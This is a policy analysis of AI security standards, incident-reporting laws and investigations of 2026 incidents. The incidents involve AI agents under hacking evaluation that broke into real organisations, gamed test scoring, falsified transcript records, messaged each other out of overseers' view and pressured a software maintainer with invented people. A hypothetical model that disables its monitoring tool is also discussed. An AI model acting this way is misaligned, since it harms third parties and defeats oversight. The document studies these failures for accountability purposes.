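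Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, and that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Both have a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, and Anthropic sells a product that customers trust with their data. Anthropic publishes the programme's rules, but to judge the dispute an outsider would also need the records of what the agents did, which neither company has released.

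Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem. In his view, every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside software to its systems, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Several existing standards cover this route. RAND's SL2 includes a review of suppliers' security, its SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, and ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 both address supplier risks. Cathedral hasn't named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic neglected one of these measures or carried it out and still missed the problem. An assessor may confirm that a company sent each supplier a questionnaire without checking what the supplier's software can reach once connected. SL1's rule of least privilege, applied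 to programs as well as people, more directly affects how far the agents could get.

A standard that covers only weights would not have covered most of this. The EU's code addresses theft and misuse of the model, so it largely excludes a sales database with no path to the weights. The Slack messages are a harder case because they may have contained the kind of know-how that the measures in RAND's newer report are meant to protect. An isolated network like the one in the SL5 draft would have kept the weights out of reach of the sales software but would not have protected the salary data.

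### How much to publish

Outsiders can confirm little about developers' security, so developers could publish more. RAND gives a good reason to want this. One security team's unusual view of the dangers may be harmless in a company that risks only its own money, but the theft of a dangerous model would harm people who had no say in how the company protected it. Governments and the public therefore need a way to judge whether that protection is good enough. Publication also pressures a company to do what it says it does.

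The case against publication is that it could help attackers. A list of suppliers would have shown Cathedral's agents where to start. The names of the people who can access the weights would help anyone who planned to bribe or threaten them. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share everything, and its SL4 requires them to treat details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive. Even a result published without details can be dangerous. If a developer announced that it had reached only SL2, criminals would know to attack it first.

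Secrecy is a poor main defence, though. From SL3 upwards, RAND tells defenders to assume that the attacker may be an employee or may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. Defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance won't work under that assumption. Secrecy can still slow the attacker down, which is a good reason to hide passwords, floor plans, staff names and unfixed flaws. There is much less reason to hide which attackers a company plans for, whether its certificate covers the weights or when an outsider last tested its defences. An attacker learns little from those facts, and the public needs them to judge the company's claims.

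As a compromise, an auditor could see the details of a company's security and the public could see the result. Accountants already write a confidential SOC 2 report and a public SOC 3 summary, and the EU's code similarly divides information between the AI Office and the public. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell their government how they protect their weights, with requirements that tighten as models improve. At SL4 and SL5, companies might also need advice from intelligence agencies.

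The public result would have to include more than the word "passed". A useful one might state that a named firm tested all the systems holding the weights of a company's frontier models against SL3 between March and June, tried to copy the weights and failed, and found two gaps, one of which the company had since closed. Publishing this would give an attacker very little help. If the open gap were serious, the auditor could tell the government at once and give the company a fixed time to repair it before publishing the result.

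This arrangement moves the public's trust from the developer to the auditor, so it depends on who chooses and pays the auditor and how the audit is done. An auditor with notes on the defences of five developers would also be a valuable new target for attackers, and would need security at least as good as the developers' own. Hardware that can attest to what is running on a machine could reduce how much secret material the auditor has to see, but it could not show whether an employee had accepted a bribe.

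## Reporting serious incidents

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original files in place, so governments, customers and other developers may learn of the theft only if someone inside the company tells them. The European Union has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

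### What a reporting rule has to settle

Suppose a developer is using its newest model to fix code internally, months before releasing it. The model switches off a monitoring tool and hides the change. An engineer notices within the hour and stops the model before it does any damage. Whether outsiders hear about this depends on how the reporting rule is worded.

The most important part of a reporting rule is its definition of an incident. If the rule covers only events that caused harm, developers don't have to report near misses, in which harm could have happened but did not, even though other developers could learn a lot from them. But a rule that covers near misses needs a lower limit. A service that answers a billion requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in ten million would have 100 near misses a day, and officials might overlook a serious one.

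A rule limited to products on sale would also miss this event, because the model had no customers yet. Developers often use a new model for their own research before they release it, so such a rule could leave out the most capable models in existence.

Reporting rules normally require the developer, which holds the logs, to report incidents. If the developer's managers choose not to report one, it can come to light only if the rules also let employees, customers or researchers report it. The response also depends on who receives the report. An emergency agency knows how to warn hospitals and power companies but may have nobody who can interpret a model's logs, while a specialist AI office may be able to interpret the logs but not know how to issue those warnings.

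An incident report filed after 15 days is more likely to identify the cause correctly than one filed after 24 hours, but it comes too late to warn anyone about an attack already under way. A rule can provide both early warning and accuracy by requiring a short notice immediately and a full account later. Officials can count incidents from a date and a one-sentence description, but they need to know the chain of events and the cause to prevent the next one.

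Finally, the rule must specify who may read the report. If it is public, other developers can fix the same fault, but attackers may learn a method that works and the company may face lawsuits. Companies would then have a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly. They may be more candid in a confidential report, but then the public can't tell whether the authorities acted on it.

### What the laws count as an incident

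California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of California's law, SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident a model must help create a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.
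- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Of these, only deception clearly covers near misses. It could apply to the model that switched off the monitoring tool, because the definition does not require a model to be on sale. But the developer first judges whether the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company that stopped its model within an hour might decide that the event did not.

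Many other worrying events fall outside the definition because they injured nobody. In April 2026, for example, forum members used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's login. They reportedly did not use it for hacking, and there is no sign that they reached its weights. On those facts, none of the three laws would have required a report.

The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm. Under the AI Act (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one user's death, the developer would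 have to report it in the EU, but probably not in the three states unless it had lost control of the model.

The EU definition, however, does not mention deception. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show they comply with the Act. It defines near misses, but signatories report them only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The event with the monitoring tool might therefore require a report in California but not in Europe.

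The rules also differ on internal use. California's report form includes a question about whether an incident involved it, and large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois impose similar duties. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although the code calls for its signatories to track serious incidents throughout the "entire model lifecycle".

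### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced most of the text with the wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

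Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, while the rules on safety frameworks and audits start in 2028. The section on incidents sets no later date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU duty to report has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from August 2, 2026.

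| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| What to report | Critical safety incident: mostly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception by a model | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
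| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe this | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate rule |
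| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Who may read it | Exempt from public records requests; officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor and other agencies | Exempt; the office may share it with other government bodies | Exempt; sharing much as in California | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security interests |
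| First official summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 | None required by the code |

A report in the three states can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report, so these provisions do not require it to correct a mistaken first account.

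The EU's code calls for much more. The first report covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories must also keep their records for at least five years. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* found that the form had no box to show whether a report was the first, an update or the last.

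Members of the public can report incidents in all three states. State officials must review developers' reports but may ignore reports from the public. Under the EU's code, the developer tells users and companies that build on its model how to report a problem to the developer or the authorities.

A developer with customers everywhere could have to file four reports on one incident. The states can reduce that number by letting a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own, if the federal rule is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of the report.

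The AI Act also has a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers report to national authorities under Article 73, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model may therefore have duties under Article 73, while the model's developer reports to the AI Office. The 2024 text normally set a deadline of 15 days, shortened to ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to fixed later dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

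### A theft discovered on a Monday morning

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday, January 11, 2027, a developer's security staff find that someone copied the weights of a frontier model over the weekend. The developer sells the model in all three states and the EU, and has signed the EU's code. The developer's duties depend on who made the copy.

| | An outsider copied the weights and nobody has come to harm | The model copied itself by deceiving the company's monitoring |
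|---|---|---|
| California | No report required | By Tuesday, January 26, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | No report required | By 09:00 on Thursday, January 14, to the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | No report required | By 09:00 on Thursday, January 14, to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
| EU code | By Saturday, January 16, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | By Saturday, January 16, to the same authorities |

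(The right-hand column assumes that the facts known on Monday already show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU dates are a plain count of calendar days.)

So the theft of a frontier model by criminals or a foreign state would not, by itself, trigger a report under any of the three state laws, but a report would be due if the stolen copy helped cause an injury. If the developer learns of the injury at 09:00 on Wednesday, January 20, it must report to New York and Illinois by 09:00 on Saturday, January 23, and to California by February 4. Counting California's 15 days from January 20 fits the law's wording better, because the theft was not yet a critical safety incident when the developer discovered it on January 11. But the 15 days arguably began on January 11, so a cautious company would report by January 26.

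The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but a theft counts as a critical safety incident only once someone has died or been injured. If the developer learned that the thieves were about to use the model against a hospital, the rule would not clearly require a warning until someone had been hurt or killed. Other laws might require one earlier, and most companies would surely call the police, but an early report would do the most good in a case like this.

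In the EU, it is uncertain for a different reason whether stolen weights count as a serious incident. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", and its glossary extends that term to unauthorised access. But the glossary also gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act's list of serious incidents doesn't mention stolen weights. Recital 115 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also covers leaks and cyberattacks separately from serious incidents.

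A company could therefore argue that a theft which has harmed nobody is not yet a serious incident. It could also argue that the code refers to breaches that its model's involvement "led to", whereas here the model itself was stolen. But the five-day deadline would make little sense if the theft of weights did not count. The theft might also qualify as serious harm to property, although the owner still has the original. If the model had not yet reached the market, the company could cite the Act's exclusion for research. Reporting by Saturday is clearly safer.

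A developer that had not signed the code would have only the Act's phrase "without undue delay" to guide its timing. If the same theft came to light on December 7, 2026, the New York and Illinois laws would not yet apply.

### Voluntary channels

Developers can also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one company finds a jailbreak that might work on other models, it can describe it to its rivals, who can test their own models the same day. A government office would take longer to pass on the warning. But outsiders can't see how often members warn each other or what they hold back. Developers outside the forum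 may not hear the warnings at all.

Governments could compare incidents more easily if they all collected the same facts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to it. The near miss with the monitoring tool would be a hazard. The framework doesn't require companies to report incidents, but it can influence laws that do. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk systems aimed to align the AI Act's monitoring of incidents with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

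Public databases collect AI incidents that are already known. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, takes submissions from anyone, and its editors link each incident to news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news automatically. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more interest from journalists. These databases are good at recording deepfakes and faulty chatbots because the public can see them. They are likely to miss a theft of weights or a model that deceives its developer, unless somebody leaks the information.

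Official figures should eventually fill part of that gap. California has received reports under its law since January 2026, but its first summary is not due until January 2027. The summary will contain anonymised totals and leave out trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions of individual reports. Since the definition requires death, injury or grave deception in most cases, readers could infer little from a total of zero about how many thefts and near misses took place.

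Coordinated disclosure, which Hurel and colleagues suggest adapting from software security, is meant to deal with a fault before it causes an incident. Whoever finds a software flaw often gives the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing it. With AI, competitors' models may have the same flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of text that broke the safeguards of open models and also worked on closed models from other companies. They themselves contacted several developers before publishing.

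In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a more standardised system for reporting flaws. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of problems, not only conventional security holes, and offer a safe harbour to researchers who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone whose product might have the flaw. Repairing the flaw is harder than reporting it. A software maker can usually fix a faulty line of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model or add a filter, and a slightly reworded attack may still succeed. Owners of an open-weight model can't recall copies already downloaded, so a private warning may give them very little extra time.

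### The incentive not to look

Reporting duties can put developers that monitor their models carefully at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each have ten reportable events in a year. One monitors its models closely and finds eight, while the other barely monitors them and finds one. The first looks eight times as dangerous, and it faces more questions from officials and a greater risk of lawsuits. The second may have met every deadline, because California's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and the EU code's runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

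New York and Illinois partly deal with this by starting the reporting period once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In the New York State Senate's announcement of the original act, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, supporters presented this wording and the 72-hour deadline as advances on California's law. The wording stops a company from delaying its report by leaving its internal investigation officially unfinished, but it doesn't help if the company never collected the facts.

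Lawmakers can also make honest reporting less risky for companies. The exemptions from public records requests help, and the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this to European rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold. In Illinois, however, incident reports go to the Attorney General, who is also the only official who can sue a developer for breaking the law. Neither the Illinois nor the New York law promises a lower penalty to a company that reports promptly.

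American aviation gives people a stronger reason to report. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA has collected more than two million reports, and it removes the names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally won't impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which makes it harder to use a report to escape blame for something serious. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report near misses, and leave actual harm and deliberate violations to the ordinary law.

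Immunity alone won't help if a company doesn't know what its models are doing, so some rules also require companies to look for incidents. Signatories of the EU's code must put suitable resources into tracking incidents, and must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Under the state laws, large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and then follow that plan. None of these texts specifies how much of a model's internal use a company must log or how closely anyone must review the logs, so a developer could follow its plan fully while doing little monitoring.

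Employees are the remaining safeguard, because they may know what their company has chosen not to report. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these employees can claim this protection when they reveal a failure to report a critical safety incident, because that failure breaks the law. In Illinois, large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their concerns. New York's amended act has no comparable section, and the EU's code lists a ban on retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture.

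The Illinois protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who was only fixing code when the model switched off its monitoring tool might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

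## Investigating incidents and acting on them

Besides reporting an incident, a developer has to stop the activity (containment), tell the people and organisations affected, preserve the evidence, find the cause, correct the fault and publish what others can learn. In 2026 developers did nearly all of this themselves, and outsiders could check only what the developers chose to show them.

### Three disclosures in two weeks

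Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. In every case, the testers had turned off some safeguards.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and had been trying to cheat in a test. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 earlier test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers a separate test, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer.

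| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Hugging Face breach: July 11–13 | From April | July 25–28 |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Anthropic, on July 23–24 | UK AISI's security team, on July 28 |
| When those affected heard | July 20 | July 27, except one organisation that Anthropic had not reached by July 30 | By August 4 |
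| When the public heard | July 21, ten days after the breach began | July 30, about three months after the earliest case | August 4, a week after discovery |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic, with Irregular, which built the tests | UK AISI; Anthropic did its own analysis |
| What changed | Wider monitoring of models' reasoning; new rules for raising the alarm | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; conditions for outside testers | Tighter internet access; monitoring while a test runs |

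### Stopping the agents and warning those affected

OpenAI had three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared software server and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the server down. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, responders took the server offline and closed the route the agents had used. They let hacking tests resume on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

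The July response had repaired a server but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour. One part of OpenAI had a warning that the leaders in charge of the response needed. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these leaders were unaware of the agents' message board and did not see why the messages mattered.

OpenAI stopped the test after another alert on July 19, and soon removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model and closely related models, but on July 29 they shut down a version they had missed. An outsider who wanted to confirm that the company had contained the agents would need a list of every running copy, which only the company could supply.

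UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert. By then the agents had been active for up to three days, because the institute had no system designed to monitor the test in real time.

Notifying those affected is the easiest step to check, because an outsider can ask them when they were told. This notice is separate from the reports that some laws require companies to send to governments. Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion when OpenAI contacted it. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing and might never have known without Anthropic's search. At one of the three organisations, Claude had got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

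### Keeping evidence that the suspects can change

OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on July 5. On July 20, it copied the message board that agents had built on the replacement server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used that copy, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

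Some of these records were unreliable because the agents had worked out how to falsify them. METR found commands with fake recorded output in about 7% of the transcripts. These fakes were small and obvious experiments, but better ones would have been harder to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster running the server by July 19, the day before OpenAI made its copy. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the message board much, but could not rule it out.

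Containment can also hinder an investigation. OpenAI encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents and barred its own researchers from using it. That made the model safer but prevented METR from running it to test an explanation. An investigator could work with a copy in a sealed facility, if the developer or a government had such a facility ready.

A company could make its evidence easier to trust by computing a digital fingerprint of its logs on the first day of an investigation and giving it to an outsider. If anyone later changed a line, the fingerprint would no longer match. It wouldn't reveal earlier changes, so this would work best if the company took a fingerprint every hour, even when no one suspects an incident.

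### Six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI did not pay METR but supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing.

METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had first announced that they did it to obtain the test's solutions. The agents could already work out the answers, but wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed their main motive.

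The researchers planned to stay for two days. They had about 285 transcripts until their third visit, when OpenAI gave them a set of almost 1,200. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the researchers' understanding "shifted greatly" after that. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but nothing obliged it to, and a report based on the first visit could have been seriously wrong.

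OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. The researchers could examine only events from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. None covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had run its own investigation or whether its planned corrections would be enough. The day before this agreement, METR had published a list of questions such an investigation could cover. The agreed questions left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

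OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it described, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught several of its errors and expected that they had missed others.

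Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides no evidence about the company's decisions, such as the advice on June 27 to let the test continue.

### Correcting the fault and telling others

OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also writing rules on who may stop a test and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. It claims that the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. An outsider could test that claim by running the monitor on the original logs, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded this kind of check.

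Some of Anthropic's corrections apply to outside testers, who could therefore report whether the company enforces them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what Anthropic now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, a test should have no internet connection, and testers should confirm the isolation each time. They should also check that the task has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to succeed. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access.

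Publication proved useful within days. Anthropic started its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first notice, and by the next day it had found all three cases, some of which had gone unnoticed since April. Other developers would have learned more from a fuller notice. Fortune (2026) noted on July 24 that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published a detailed account later that month, 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI did not publish its technical report until August 26.

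First accounts of incidents also change. On July 30 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the model is inclined to do). A month later it also named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, because the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. The other was a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September Anthropic reported a new total of four incidents after a much larger scan, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts.

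### One event, two investigators

UK AISI ran the July test and Anthropic built the model that took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, so each had a reason to emphasise the other's part in what happened.

In its first account, UK AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But the institute noted that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. It could not yet say when the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts five possible contributing factors in the institute's technical report.

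Anthropic, unlike the institute, could study how training shapes such behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tried misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that it did so in Mythos 5.

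The institute's follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), tested the most charitable explanation, that the model believed its target was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a harsher description than the institute had used in August.

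The two accounts are more convincing together because each organisation admitted something to its own disadvantage, and because one could replay the test while the other could experiment with training. But both accounts come from the organisations responsible. Both organisations planned to have METR review the incident.

### Calls for an outside investigation

On July 30, fifteen people, most of them from advocacy and research groups, asked President Trump to open a government investigation into the OpenAI incident with help from independent auditors. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they praised OpenAI for reporting the incident diligently. They wanted the investigation to establish how the breach occurred, whether safeguards and reporting had been adequate, and how to prevent another breach. They hoped the findings would lead to clear rules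 on testing and on what companies must disclose about their internal models. The White House accord on internal controls and audits followed in September.

Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) made a similar appeal to Congress the next day, July 31. The same day, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, concerned that it had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. Rep. Casar's office sent a letter asking for the logs and calling for hearings. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing to its published reports and the work of METR and Redwood. In a second letter, released by his office, Casar called this reply "insufficient" and complained that the company had still not released the logs.

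In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent 16 questions, due by October 1, and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. METR could not examine the decision to continue testing. But a letter from a member of Congress is only a request. A committee has to issue a subpoena to force a company to produce documents.

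A lawsuit against OpenAI is another way to get the evidence. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that destroys records. Plaintiffs could ask for the logs that Casar did not get, and for the messages behind the decision of June 27. OpenAI might resist part of such a request by arguing that the work of CrowdStrike and other experts is confidential because it hired them to assist its lawyers. Courts don't always accept this argument. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it.

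Lawsuits are slow, however, and court orders often keep the evidence secret. A settlement can end the case before the public sees any of the evidence. A court may also be able to decide who owes compensation without finding out how to prevent the next incident.

### What a standing board would need

In the United States, a permanent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates every civil aviation accident, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine anyone or write rules. In the 2010s the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board, and the incidents of 2026 show what such a body would need.

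An investigation board would need the power to obtain evidence without a company's consent, starting with the power to order that records be preserved. In the OpenAI case, that power would have to cover several companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not confirm that they were investigating the same attack until July 20, when they compared notes and found the same stolen credentials in both sets of records. A board with both companies' logs could have looked for such matches itself. The board would also set the dates and questions of each investigation and decide whether to extend it.

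Investigators also have to be separate from whoever assigns blame, for the same reason that pilots can report unsafe events to NASA instead of the regulator. American law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages. Regulators and courts can still punish wrongdoing, but they have to build their own case. For AI, the law would also have to stop a company from keeping its logs from regulators and courts by giving them to the investigation board.

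The technical staff would need to include people who can investigate a model as well as a network. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. This work takes skilled people, secure computers and a lot of computing power. Developers can pay these people far more than a government usually does, and an investigator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a conflict of interest.

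Some critics suspect companies of hiding the worst, while Pinsent Masons reports that others wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models. An investigating board with no product to sell could answer both doubts more believably than the companies can.

### Where aviation is a poor guide

A plane crash is hard to miss, but Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months, even by organisations whose systems Claude had entered. A board that relied on company reports would miss incidents nobody had detected, so it would need some power to inspect records even when there was no known incident. That goes well beyond what accident investigators normally do.

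Aircraft also carry standard flight recorders built to survive a crash. AI developers decide what to log and how long to keep it, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. Before an AI board could work as the NTSB does, developers would need to follow a common rule on what to record and store the records where the models cannot reach them.

AI incidents also need faster investigation than air accidents. Major air accident investigations commonly take a year or two, which is acceptable when an aircraft model stays in service for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. Under international rules, air accident investigators normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days, and an AI board could do the same. Researchers can also replay an AI incident hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, as UK AISI did, whereas the NTSB cannot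 rerun a crash. To do this, they need continued access to the model.

Air accident investigators can leave enforcement to others because aviation has regulators that can ground planes. The Transportation Department has to answer the NTSB's recommendations to it within 90 days. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, so an AI incident board's recommendations might go to the company that had the incident, which could ignore them.

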